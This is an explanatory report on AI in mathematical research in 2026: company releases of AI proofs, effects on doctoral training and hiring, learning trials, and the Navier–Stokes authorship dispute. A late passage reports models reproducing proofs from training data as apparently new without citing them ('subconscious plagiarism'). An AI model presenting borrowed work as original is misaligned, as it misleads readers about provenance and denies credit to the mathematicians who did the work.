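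Calegari complained about the writing but was impressed by what some of the papers proved. The best-known result is the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians already knew that the zeros in the Riemann hypothesis lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1, but they had excluded them only from a thin sliver of it that narrows towards nothing. The model proved that no zeros lie to the right of 7/8 or, by symmetry, to the left of 1/8, which rules out a quarter of the strip. Calegari called it "a very strong intermediate result" and wrote that nobody had imagined proving it without also proving the full hypothesis.

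OpenAI took more care with this paper than with most. It had a formal proof, and a person edited the text for readability. OpenAI also said that the result did not come from its standard procedure, so the model probably needed much more than three hours. The paper is therefore not a reliable guide to how long the other results in the release took or how well the other papers read.

Others thought the whole exercise was wrong. The Association for Human Mathematics wrote that mathematicians had not asked for this work, and it rejected OpenAI's claim that the work advanced the subject. This rejection goes too far if it means nobody can learn from the results. Constantin also reports that one mathematician who had worked on Navier–Stokes doubted that OpenAI had properly checked all the results.

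AGMAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion", a mild comment given that OpenAI had just turned down the group's first request. Hairer had predicted that companies would use AGMAI's words for their own publicity, and OpenAI did cite its consultation with the group while continuing the practice the group had asked it to stop. But the advice also gave everyone else a public list of what mathematicians had asked for, which they could use as a standard to judge the company. Without it, critics would first have had to argue about whether 4,000 attempts or ten prompts were enough.

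### Anthropic and Google

AGMAI offers its recommendations to any company whose models are likely to affect mathematics, but its announcement names only OpenAI. It is unclear whether Anthropic or Google has replied to the declaration or agreed to follow AGMAI's advice.

Both companies had announced mathematical results before the declaration, and Anthropic had released its results at least as informally as OpenAI had. In August, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a result in a 24,000-character post on X that consisted entirely of plus and minus signs. It described a set of perpendicular vectors pointing to the corners of a 668-dimensional cube. A computer can check such a construction quickly, so the format did not cast doubt on its correctness. But the post did not explain how the construction was found or cite earlier work.

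Anthropic also continued to pursue famous problems after the declaration. Alpöge announced a result about the Riemann hypothesis ten weeks later. Because a mathematician announced it, the main question under AGMAI would be whether he fully understood the proof. If he did, the ordinary rules would apply, and he would owe the field a readable paper and some talks.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the development of new models. The Harvard Crimson mentions this in its article about Wood, who declined to comment because she did not consider herself expert enough on AI in general. A slower pace would give mathematicians more time to digest results from existing models. But Amodei was talking about AI development as a whole, so his appeal does not show that Anthropic has accepted the signatories' argument about mathematics.

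### Learned societies, funders and governments

Mathematicians' own organisations had started work before September. It is unclear whether the International Mathematical Union has gone beyond its endorsement of the Leiden Declaration in response to the medalists.

The American Mathematical Society also has an advisory group on AI, which predates the declaration. The society's *Advisory Group on Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical Community* lists the group's subjects as the role of mathematics in developing AI, the effects of AI on research and the community, and its use in publishing and education. The society's president sets the number of members, who serve two-year terms. The group could take up the training of students and the habits of mathematicians, which AGMAI's advice on releases does not cover. However, its description gives it no authority over universities or journals,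 and it is unclear what it has done since September.

AGMAI's plan depends on research funders too, because it wants existing nonprofits to distribute the companies' money. These nonprofits have committees and procedures for choosing projects, which AGMAI lacks, and mathematicians might trust them more than they would trust OpenAI. It is not known whether any foundation has agreed to do this. It is also unclear whether OpenAI would let others make the decisions, since it has said only that it will fund events about "major results produced by AI". If OpenAI organises those events itself, mathematicians may spend their time on the results it considers important, which AGMAI wanted to prevent.

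Governments could reduce unequal access in a way that AGMAI cannot, by paying for public computing. The Leiden group had asked them to do this in June. It would let university mathematicians run more ambitious searches, but it would not give them access to companies' internal models, which produced the results that upset people most. It is unclear whether any government has acted on the Fields Medalists' declaration, which did not ask governments for anything specific.

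The signatories also expected other scientific and creative professions to face the same gap between what people wanted from AI and what they got. Wood agrees, telling The Harvard Crimson that mathematics is "a microcosm for what one sees in society". Both statements come from mathematicians, and it is unclear whether any other profession has taken up the argument. The Association for Human Mathematics pointed out that OpenAI was already defending lawsuits over alleged plagiarism and copyright infringement. Those cases are about a company's use of other people's work and don't test the signatories' broader claim that people can lose something valuable even when an AI system gives them exactly the result they asked for.

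## Whether young mathematicians can still learn to do research

A doctoral student in mathematics usually begins with a problem that her supervisor picked. The supervisor looks for an unanswered question that a beginner could plausibly answer in a year or two and that will teach her useful techniques. She reads, gets stuck, and finds that most of what she tries fails. If it goes well, she eventually proves something, writes it up and moves on to a second problem that she has partly chosen herself. After about five years she has a thesis and a few papers. Universities then use her papers and senior mathematicians' letters to decide whether to give her a temporary research post (a postdoc) and later a permanent one.

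According to *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research*, students who spend years working through technical arguments develop intuitions about when an approach to a proof is promising, when a problem is leading them astray, and what would make an interesting new direction. Little of this is visible in their theses, but mathematicians rely on it for the rest of their careers.

A beginner's problem therefore both trains her and gives her a result that can get her a post. Coda Story reports that mathematicians worry that students are no longer learning properly and that there will be no jobs for them when they graduate. These fears have different causes. Students may stop learning because they can always get the answer, whether the problem is long solved or still open. Even those who have never used a chatbot may find that their work no longer earns them posts, because AI systems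 can now solve the open problems that beginners used to solve. The signatories wrote about the danger to learning and did not mention hiring.

### What Gowers learned from cubes

Gowers tells a story about working on Fermat's Last Theorem as a child to support the signatories' claim that people learn from problems they fail to solve. The theorem says that two positive whole numbers raised to the same power, if that power is above the second, never add up to another whole number raised to that power. He started with cubes, where the theorem means that the difference between two cubes is never itself a cube. To make the task easier still, he wrote out only the differences between neighbouring cubes.

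| Cubes | 1 | 8 | 27 | 64 | 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First differences | 7 | 19 | 37 | 61 | |
| Second differences | 12 | 18 | 24 | | |
| Third differences | 6 | 6 | | | |

None of 7, 19, 37 and 61 is a cube, but he could not see why. He took differences again and got 12, 18 and 24, which rise in equal steps, so a third round gives 6 every time. Then he tried other powers. Squares settle at 2 after two rounds, cubes at 6 after three, and fourth powers at 24 after four. He found that, in general, *n*th powers settle at *n*!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*.

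Gowers did not yet know how to put this into algebra. The difference between (*n*+1)³ and *n*³ is 3*n*² + 3*n* + 1, because the cubes cancel. The difference between neighbouring values of that expression is 6*n* + 6, and the difference after that is 6. Each round removes the highest power, as it does for any polynomial. When Gowers met this topic in class some years later, he understood it much better than he would have without his "happy hours" of playing with differences.

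It made no progress on Fermat's Last Theorem. Even if it had fully succeeded, it would have covered only consecutive cubes such as 27 and 64, not pairs such as 8 and 125.

If he had asked a chatbot for the proof, it would have given him Euler's argument or a modern version, and very few 11-year-olds could follow either. He would have learned that the case had already been proved and would have had no reason to write out any differences. He would have missed his discovery about polynomials and some practice at replacing a hopeless problem with an easier one. Nobody would have noticed the loss, because he would still have met difference sequences in class, though he would have understood them less well.

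But if he had reached the row of sixes himself and only then asked a chatbot why it was constant, the chatbot could have shown him the algebra, and he might have got further than he did alone.

This is one story about a future Fields Medalist, and Gowers warns that he has reconstructed it from a few traces of memory half a century old. Still, he learned something from the cube case even though Euler had settled it long before. An AI company likewise does not spoil a problem for learners merely by solving it, as long as they can avoid looking at the solution. The danger is to doctoral students, who need problems that nobody has solved because proving a known theorem again will not get them a job.

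### The Danus experiment

In May 2026, Ronnie Cheng told Shurui Liu, a mathematician at Stanford, that he had just finished a paper whose main results GPT-5.5 Pro could not prove. Liu's group was building AI systems for mathematical research, and Cheng let them try the problem and delayed posting his paper, according to Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Weinreich opens his essay against AI with what happened next, because Cheng's paper was typical of the dense, specialised work that makes up most of the research literature.

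*Tangent classes for matroid building sets* (2026) is about matroids. A matroid records which subsets of a collection are independent, in the sense that directions in space can be independent. Some matroids come from a geometric space, which has tangent directions at every point. Mathematicians can summarise these directions in an algebraic object called a tangent class. Other matroids do not come from a geometric space. Cheng constructed an analogous object for all matroids.

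In *Tangent classes of matroids and wonderful compactifications*, Cheng and Liu (2026) gave three AI systems the same prompt, which asked for a tangent class with certain properties and a rigorous proof. They withheld Cheng's paper from all three. Only the system called Danus succeeded. GPT-5.5 Pro made no progress. Rethlas, in which one AI agent writes a proof and another referees it, produced three drafts, and the referee rejected them all.

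Danus runs many copies of the Rethlas loop at once. A coordinating agent, which did no mathematics itself, divided the problem among seven workers. Each worker tried to prove small statements and submitted each proof to a separate checker that had not seen how the worker arrived at it. If the checker accepted the proof, the statement went into a shared store where every other worker could use it. Between 14 and 18 June, in about 50 hours of active running, Danus accumulated 3,157 such statements. The final theorem depended on 664 of them (499 according to Liu's later notes). The system also logged 496 obstacles and 151 counterexamples. A student who had run into that many obstacles herself would have remembered some of them for her next problem.

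The result is impressive, but Danus did not do everything Cheng did. Cheng had already found the question and knew that it had an answer, and the prompt listed the properties the answer should have. Choosing those properties is a large part of this kind of research. Danus also relied on mathematicians' published work, including a 2025 paper in which Cheng had studied the tangent bundle of a general matroid. One of Danus's main proofs starts from results in that paper.

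Partly because of the notation in the prompt, Danus at first solved only an easier version of the problem, which allowed fractions where the original required whole numbers. Cheng and Liu pointed out the mistake, which was their only mathematical intervention, and Danus fixed it. They then checked the manuscript and found one lemma without a valid proof, although the lemma is true and Cheng's own paper has a short proof of it.

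They also found the text hard to read. It skips steps, does not always explain new concepts, and has section titles that no matroid theorist would recognise, such as "Fan-support guard" and "Proof of the closeout certificate". This was also a single problem, which the system's builders chose by coincidence.

Even so, the experiment is relevant to both fears about students. If Liu's group had run Danus before Cheng started, Cheng would have had much less to publish. The two authors could also tell that Danus had answered the wrong version and repair the lemma, at least partly because one of them had spent a long time on the problem himself. If students stop doing such work, fewer people will be able to check manuscripts like this one.

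By September the group had replaced Danus with Pharos, a system built for stronger models. Liu describes Danus as imitating a research group of junior students, and Pharos as imitating a group of top PhDs with a leader. In one test Pharos found a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, a result in geometry that Shigefumi Mori, one of the signatories, first proved in 1979. The proof took 20 hours, with no human help, and used less than two weeks' allowance of a Pro subscription. A supervisor who mainly wants a theorem can now get one more cheaply than by training a student, though training is still needed to produce a mathematician.

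### Why Tsimerman stopped taking students

Weinreich reports that Jacob Tsimerman stopped taking graduate students because he did not know how to guarantee them a research career. That is a concern about jobs, and as far as this second-hand account shows, he did not say that a student could no longer learn mathematics from him.

The decision is consistent with his forecast that AI will be better than mathematicians within two years. A student who started in 2026 would finish around 2031, three years after he expects this to happen. But supervisors could never guarantee a research career, and most people with a doctorate in mathematics never got one. He could have told applicants what he expects and let them decide. If many supervisors made the same decision as he did, the field would lose its next generation even if his forecast proved wrong. Klainerman, as reported earlier, gave the young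 people who asked him the opposite advice.

Students' views changed quickly. In March a PhD student about to graduate summed up *Early-stage mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026) by advising readers not to worry too much, but added that this advice might be outdated for anyone reading it after March, which it probably was. In October an anonymous PhD student wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?* (2026) of a "heartbroken" decision to leave academia after the doctorate.

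The student believed that the profession was turning into "something alien", and found it frightening that a company could disrupt a whole discipline so fast. These were the student's reasons, rather than job security or the thought that AI could do better mathematics. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a professor at the University of Connecticut, urged colleagues with permanent or tenure-track posts to read the essay, because many students think the same way (*A Response to “Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?”*, 2026).

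Three doctoral students at MIT, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, wanted to write to their department about AI and drew up a short questionnaire for their fellow students. It spread to nearly 60 universities and received 268 anonymous replies from graduate students and postdocs, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 76.3% of respondents expected more difficulty getting an academic post. About as many said AI had reduced their motivation to do research, and 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics.

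More than half of the respondents who used AI in their research disliked doing so, yet over 60% of those users paid for a subscription with their own money. About 17% of the respondents spent $200 a month from a student's stipend or a postdoc's salary on the most expensive version of ChatGPT. DeepTech suggests they did so mostly for fear of falling behind.

The survey probably overstates the pessimism. People passed the questionnaire on to one another, and those who were upset had more reason to fill it in. Those who said they were less likely to stay may also not leave. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, treats the answers as a sign of a dying field, but answers from 268 volunteers can't establish that. However, they replied before Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that news is unlikely to have made them more optimistic.

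The survey's headline figures concern jobs and morale rather than learning, though both can affect learning indirectly, since a student who expects no career has less reason to spend eight months stuck on a problem. According to a Chinese blog on population research, senior mathematicians can use AI to extend judgement they already have, while young ones may lose the practice they need to develop it (严肃的人口学八卦 (2026), in *《模型一代》一文爆火，为什么年轻人是受AI冲击影响最大的人群*).

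### What controlled trials say about learning

No trial has followed doctoral students in mathematics to compare those who use AI with those who don't, but researchers have tested the general claim that people learn less when a machine supplies the answers.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant trial in mathematics, which involved nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each session, a teacher went over a topic, and the students practised on exercises and then sat an exam on the same material without notes or computers. During practice, one group had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. The second group had a version that gave hints from teachers and held back the solution. The third group had only their books and notes.

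The ordinary chatbot raised marks on the practice exercises by 48%, and the hint-giving version raised them by 127%. But in the exam, students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, and they did not realise that they had learned less. Students who had practised with the hint-giving version did about as well as those without AI.

This matches Gowers's story well. Students got answers too early, missed the practice, and could not see what they had missed. But at best, students who used AI did as well as those who did not, so the trial offers no evidence that hints improved what students could do alone. It also used 2023 chatbots, which often got the exercises wrong.

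Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a similar test on adults in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. The study came from Anthropic, which sells AI tools to programmers and had little commercial reason to hope for the result. They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete a task with a software library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without help. The group with AI averaged 50% and the group without it 67%. The gap was about 0.74 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread), which would put a typical AI user at about the 23rd percentile of the other group. The AI users finished the task slightly faster, but that difference could have been due to chance.

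Within the AI group, people who asked the assistant for explanations did much better than people who had it write all the code. That fits the result from Turkey, but the participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

Both trials suggest that the harm depends largely on how people use AI, and that they learn least when it does the work for them.

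The trial with programmers is probably the closer match to a doctorate. Doctoral students are also adults who must learn an unfamiliar technique while using it to produce something, and they face the same temptation to let the machine do the work. The school trial is less comparable, because a school exercise has a known answer and takes minutes. A research problem may take two years, the conjecture may turn out to be false, and the student has to decide along the way what to try next. Neither trial measured the ability to make those decisions or to choose a good problem, and neither lasted long enough to show whether people caught up later.

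A doctoral student also has some advantages over a school student. Her supervisor can ask her every week to explain her argument at the blackboard, which she will usually struggle to do if she has copied it. She has also chosen the subject and wants to understand it, unlike many teenagers in a mathematics class. But her career depends on finished papers, and the harm from relying on a chatbot may not show for years, whereas a school student who lets one do her exercises does worse in an exam a few days later. The trials therefore make the signatories' concern more credible, but they do not measure how large the effect is at research level.

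### Admissions, hiring and the thesis

Admissions figures cannot yet show whether students are turning away. Most students who began a doctorate in autumn 2026 had applied before the first big results in May. Those who applied after the Navier–Stokes announcement will mostly start in 2027, and many were still filling in their applications when the survey came out. Departments may also admit fewer students for reasons unrelated to AI, such as university budgets.

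Hiring has begun to change, at least formally. In September Amit Harlev, a PhD student at Cornell, asked hiring committees not to wait for one another (Harlev (2026), in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*). He wanted this season's job advertisements to name the activities that a department thinks will stay valuable as AI improves, and committees to give those activities real weight. Without that information, a student with a year left can't tell whether to spend it on a third paper or on something else.

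In November, the committee that selects mathematicians for permanent junior posts at the CNRS, France's national research organisation, published its rules as CoNRS Section 01's *Advice for the 2027 CR competition* (2026). Candidates submit at most seven works in place of a full publication list, and discuss no more than three contributions in detail. For each highlighted work, they explain how and why they used generative AI, and with what result. They must write their research reports without it. The committee promises to keep applications out of AI tools, and not to penalise anyone for using AI in research or for avoiding it. Weinreich, by contrast, wanted departments to favour work done without AI.

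The limit of seven works removes most of the reward for generating papers in bulk. In *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, Huiberts recommends a limit of three, which every hiring committee she has sat on has used. If a committee reads only three papers, she points out, any others count for nothing. These limits solve the problem of volume, but a committee with three excellent papers still cannot tell how much of them the candidate understood, and the French committee relies on candidates to declare their use of AI honestly.

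*Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) therefore proposes that committees rely more on watching people do mathematics. Hiring and graduate education would give more weight to talks, discussion, oral examinations, mentoring and collaborative work, and papers alone would no longer be decisive. Etingof and Gerovitch help to run PRIMES, an MIT programme in which school students do research, so they have long experience of judging beginners who have few or no papers.

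Their plan would largely separate the two purposes of a beginner's problem. If a department hired people based on an hour of close questioning, a student could prepare by working through a theorem that a machine had proved last year, and it would not matter that the machine got there first. But questioning candidates would take far more of the committee's time than reading publication lists, and it would favour people who think fast and speak confidently, especially in their first language, though many good researchers do neither. Moradifam (2026), in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, also notes that oral exams are hard to run consistently across large classes or different institutions. He suggests that AI systems might one day conduct them, though the students in the MIT survey might object.

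The thesis itself seems to have changed less. It is unclear whether any university has altered what a doctoral thesis in mathematics must contain. A group of researchers in symplectic geometry (the geometry that grew out of the mathematics of motion) published advice in Proofs and Prompts' *Recommendations on the use of AI for PhD students and supervisors* (2026). The group allows AI as a tool but insists that people decide which questions are important and whether a result is interesting. It believes AI has affected PhD students most, "both professionally and psychologically", and admits that its guidelines may soon be obsolete.

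### The case for starting sooner

Some mathematicians think beginners stand to gain more than anyone. Moradifam argues that getting help with advanced mathematics used to depend on where a student was. A student in a strong department could ask someone there, while one elsewhere might wait years for someone who knew the subject. He says an AI system will explain a graduate-level topic at any hour, as often as a student likes, without making the student feel stupid for asking. He adds that rich students could always pay someone to take the struggle out of their homework, so AI has only made an old temptation cheaper.

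This argument is strongest for the long period of reading before research. In many fields a student spends a year or two learning definitions and standard results before she can understand an open problem. If a good tutor cut that to six months, she would have more time for the part of her training that teaches judgement. But Moradifam offers no data, and he limits the claim about advanced material to people who are "already mathematically mature".

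Beginners may also find research problems in what AI systems leave undone. Liu gives an example from his work with Cheng. They asked Rethlas to prove or disprove a 2017 conjecture about certain polynomials attached to matroids, and after five hours it returned only a counterexample. Cheng and Liu then worked out the general method behind the counterexample, gave it a geometric meaning, and used it to refute a second conjecture, from 2016, that they had never mentioned to the system. They had to understand the system's argument to do this, and it allowed them to publish more than the system had found.

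A student could learn a lot from a project like that, and a supervisor could set one in an afternoon. It is less clear whether such projects will last, because nobody had asked Rethlas to generalise, and a stronger system with a better prompt might have done so. In another of Liu's examples, two researchers asked Pharos to find a common framework for two problems, and it wrote a manuscript within an hour. The researchers then spent several days simplifying and clarifying the proof.

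In May, Etingof (2026) had advised beginners doing such work to use AI to know more mathematics, and to keep up with the mathematics in anything they discuss with it. A student who follows this advice will learn from a machine's proof much as earlier students learned from a published one. This takes discipline, because it slows her down while others post papers they have not understood. She will find it easier if the people who hire her can tell whether applicants understand their own papers.

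A beginner whose department pays for the best models has an advantage over one who pays $200 a month herself or goes without. Torres (2026), in *No. 031*, reports that in October the Simons Foundation, which funds research in mathematics, launched a $15 million programme that includes access to AI tools for researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI are paying part of the cost. The programme also funds workshops on standards for evaluating AI, so the two companies will help pay for the standards mathematicians use to judge their products.

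## Who gets credit for results that AI produces

When a hiring committee reads a candidate's papers, it assumes that the candidate found the results in them. The names and date on a paper also show who proved a result first, and readers use the names to see whom to ask about a doubtful step and who has to repair it. Pure mathematicians usually list authors alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who had the main idea, and every author is responsible for the whole paper.

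In early September, Tao illustrated how much a career can depend on being first by retelling the history of a result about prime numbers as if today's AI companies had existed at the time. In reality, Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer, proved in 2013 that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. James Maynard, who had just finished his doctorate, soon found a stronger method, and a large online collaboration called Polymath8 brought the number down to 246. In Tao's version, as eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026) summarises it, Zhang remains an adjunct lecturer, and Maynard, who in fact won a Fields Medal and signed the declaration, leaves the field.

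People who argue about AI and credit often treat three complaints as one. The first is that a paper doesn't cite published work it relies on, which its authors can fix by adding a citation. The second is that someone has used another person's unpublished idea. A later citation can't fully fix this, because that person has lost the chance to publish first. The third is that nobody understands a proof. This may not wrong anyone, but it means no one can properly answer for the proof. Mathematicians made all three complaints about Navier–Stokes.

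### Before the Navier–Stokes announcement

Tristan Buckmaster says that he and Levent Alpöge worked together privately for about a year, without involving New York University or Anthropic, and that he paid for his group's AI tools from research funds. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and put all their drafts into Codex. On 15 August they proved that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth outside force, and a week later they verified the proof in Lean. They believed they also had a proof for an easier version of the Navier–Stokes problem, but they had not solved the problem itself.

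The rumours that reached OpenAI on 1 September were about Anthropic's models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed that the company wanted to see if its own models could do the same, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. The rumours were mostly wrong. Elliot Glazer, who runs mathematics at the research group Epoch AI, tried to trace them. In a post that eChai Ventures reproduces, he wrote that nobody spreading them at OpenAI could point to a source outside the company. He later heard that the original rumour was that Claude had proved two Millennium conjectures true, Navier–Stokes and Hodge.

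More accurate information may also have been circulating. Buckmaster says Alpöge received tips that someone had told OpenAI about their progress. On 3 September Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician at the company that the work was a personal project and that he and Alpöge would publish soon. The mathematician replied the same day that details would help to avoid competing, and offered computing power.

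OpenAI's account omits this exchange. OpenAI says it approached the pair after finishing its own proof and checking it in Lean, when it still believed the pair had also solved Navier–Stokes. On Sunday 6 September, Buckmaster spoke twice by phone, without Alpöge, to Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, and another employee. Late the next evening, Buckmaster released the pair's papers and a four-page statement about what had happened.

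### Two accounts of the phone calls

According to Buckmaster, OpenAI made him two offers. Under the first, he and Alpöge would post their Euler result, and OpenAI would post its Navier–Stokes result the next day. Under the second, once the Euler result was out, Buckmaster alone would write the Navier–Stokes paper and acknowledge that OpenAI's model had solved the problem. He says Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed from authorship because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Buckmaster declined both offers. He recalls that when he said he would go public if OpenAI went ahead, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?"

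TNW reports that Bubeck gave his version on X on 8 September. He agrees that they discussed making Buckmaster lead author of a rewritten Navier–Stokes paper, and that he said it would be simpler if Alpöge did not work for Anthropic. He thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. He denies ever asking to take Alpöge's name off Alpöge's own work. He apologised for the remark about Buckmaster's career. He says he made it after Buckmaster had threatened to go to the press with unfounded accusations, and that he withdrew it immediately.

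Alpöge wrote that he would have been glad to collaborate and did not care about authorship of that step. He also wrote that he had overheard OpenAI offering a Millennium prize if he were no longer an author of the paper. Nobody else has confirmed this. Altman says only that OpenAI offered to suggest the pair for the prize.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines did. In both, the dispute was over authorship of a paper about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which neither Buckmaster nor Alpöge had found. OpenAI offered Buckmaster authorship although, by his account, he had not seen the proof. It had a practical reason to do so, because someone had to turn the agents' output into mathematics that people could read, and Bubeck says nobody on his team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics. But the offer also shows that when only one company has a proof, it can choose the author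 and pass over a qualified person who works for a competitor.

### Whether OpenAI used the pair's ideas

Buckmaster told NPR there was "so much circumstantial evidence" that OpenAI knew more about the pair's work than it let on. He added that the agents, rather than a person, might have known. In his statement, he wrote more cautiously that he did not know whether OpenAI had used the pair's data and that he was not accusing anyone.

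Part of his evidence is the route OpenAI took. He knew of almost nobody else who was trying to settle the Millennium problem with a smooth outside force, and he doubts that a model would arrive at this approach in a few days from the problem statement alone. He also says OpenAI first told the pair that its model had needed very little human input, but over the calls he learned that a whole team had worked on the problem with an enormous amount of computing power. When Alpöge began reading OpenAI's proof after its release, he thought it was less like the Euler proof he and Buckmaster had published than another one they had.

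OpenAI has a good answer about the route its agents took. It says it gave them all four official versions of the problem, including the two with an outside force. The agents' stored copy of the internet probably also included the work that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had published years before. If the rumour was that Claude had proved Navier–Stokes "true", it pointed away from a breakdown. The agents' first success was on the Euler equations with no outside force, a harder case than the one the pair had published.

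However, people at OpenAI also steered the search, so anyone there who had heard about the pair's method could have favoured it when choosing which insights to pass on. Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, defended the company against the charge of training on the pair's work, but he wrote that it had followed a path "partly based on rumors of a strategy that might work". OpenAI mentions rumours of solutions but not of a strategy.

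OpenAI says the two teams' proofs "differ significantly". Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI solved the Euler problem by a different method from the pair's, but the Navier–Stokes problem by a similar one. Bubeck told reporters that the company had not prompted its models with the pair's prompts or proofs.

His denial does not cover training. OpenAI says nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It considers it unlikely, but "cannot rule out", that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. De-identifying a draft proof removes names and other personal details but leaves the mathematics in place. OpenAI began training the new model on 28 August, 13 days after the pair had their Euler proof, and Buckmaster took this as an admission that the training data came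 from after their discovery. The start date does not show when OpenAI collected the data, so it neither confirms nor rules out his suspicion.

| Question | What is on record | What is disputed or unknown | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI start? | OpenAI and Altman say rumours prompted it | Whether anyone there also knew the pair's method | Internal messages from the first week of September |
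| Why did it use an outside force? | OpenAI says its agents tried all four official versions | Whether a tip led staff to favour this route | The prompts and agents' logs, with times |
| Did the drafts in Codex help? | OpenAI calls this unlikely but can't rule it out | Whether any draft was in the training data | The pair's account settings and a search of the training data |
| Did Bubeck try to exclude Alpöge? | Bubeck says he objected to an Anthropic employee as author of OpenAI's work | Whether he asked for Alpöge's removal, and from what | Notes or recordings of the calls, if anyone kept them |
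| Was the pair's work independent of Anthropic? | Buckmaster says their employers were not involved | Bubeck says they admitted using internal Anthropic models | Records of which models they used |

OpenAI could settle most of this by letting an independent investigator see its logs and training data. Even if the investigation cleared the company completely, OpenAI would still have started the work because it thought somebody else had finished. That breaks no rule of authorship, and it rarely did much harm when a competitor needed months or years to catch up rather than 88 hours.

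### Published work that goes uncited

Nobody accuses OpenAI or the pair of taking unpublished ideas from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whose complaint, if they had one, would be about recognition. Martínez-Zoroa developed the underlying technique in his 2021 doctoral thesis, when most specialists were using computer simulations to look for a breakdown. OpenAI's post announcing the result mentioned neither man. "It would have been nice to do this ourselves," Martínez-Zoroa said. Charles Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that the two were the heroes of the story. Buckmaster credited them with the basic idea and wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal.

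Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University was one of the mathematicians who complained about OpenAI's August results. He said the sphere-packing result relied on a paper he had published in 2016, and accused the company of "running roughshod over the work of others". Ten results are too few to show how often AI systems leave out sources. Missing citations are also easy to undercount, because only a reader who knows the older paper would notice that it wasn't cited.

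In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had done useful work by finding published papers that he had missed, but other people had solved the problems.

Tony Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a more systematic test in January 2026. They gave Gemini 700 problems that Bloom's website listed as open, and human experts examined the most promising answers. This produced answers to 13 problems, of which five seemed to be new and eight were already in the literature. For some of the eight, the model had written its own proof before the experts found the older one. Feng and colleagues warned of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument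 from its training data without any sign that it has done so.

The test shows that a correct proof is not necessarily a new result. But eight out of 13 is not a plagiarism rate, because the problems were obscure and many had stayed on the list only because nobody had searched hard enough. On a famous problem, dozens of specialists would recognise an old solution at once.

AI can also hide sources that a human author would have named. Weinreich reports that tens of papers following up on the Jacobian counterexample appeared within a week, many written with a lot of help from AI. He fears that people will generate their own paraphrases of an argument instead of citing it, until ideas circulate without any fixed text or author.

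### What the rules say

Most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) explains that the committee holds that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. arXiv, the online repository where most mathematicians post papers before journals referee them, adopted a similar policy in January 2023. Authors must report significant use of generative AI, may not list it as an author, and take full responsibility for everything in the paper, however they produced it. The American Mathematical Society, the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics and the International Mathematical Union's publishing committee have issued related guidance.

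The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* starts from the same principle but is more specific about what it requires of people. It places responsibility for a paper's correctness, and for complete and accurate citations, "exclusively with the human authors". It also calls for papers to have a separate section listing the tools and computing resources the authors used. The Royal Dutch Mathematical Society has endorsed the declaration, as has the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the main library of mathematics written in Lean.

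Under these rules a machine can't be an author, but there may be no person who qualifies either. If nobody understands a proof well enough to answer for it, nobody can honestly sign the paper. A journal can reject such a paper, but a company can still post it on its own website, as OpenAI did with Navier–Stokes.

The rules also don't settle whether a company may be listed as an author. OpenAI's paper on the unit distance problem, published in May, lists "OpenAI" as its only author. When a writer on the Computational Complexity blog named the researchers who had prompted the model and checked the proof, Bubeck objected that the achievement belonged to the whole company and that it was wrong to single out the people at the end of the process.

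### Cogentic and Carlo Pagano

Google DeepMind posted a result on 2 December that tests these rules. Every whole number splits into primes in only one way, but this fails in some larger number systems. If one adds √−5 to the whole numbers, for instance, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of these factors splits further. Number systems that contain the square root of a negative number, known as imaginary quadratic fields, each have a class group, a finite set that measures how badly unique factorisation fails.

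In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted what class groups look like on average. One of their predictions is that a class group has, on average, exactly 2 elements for which combining five copies gives the identity (the group's equivalent of zero). The identity itself is always one of these elements.

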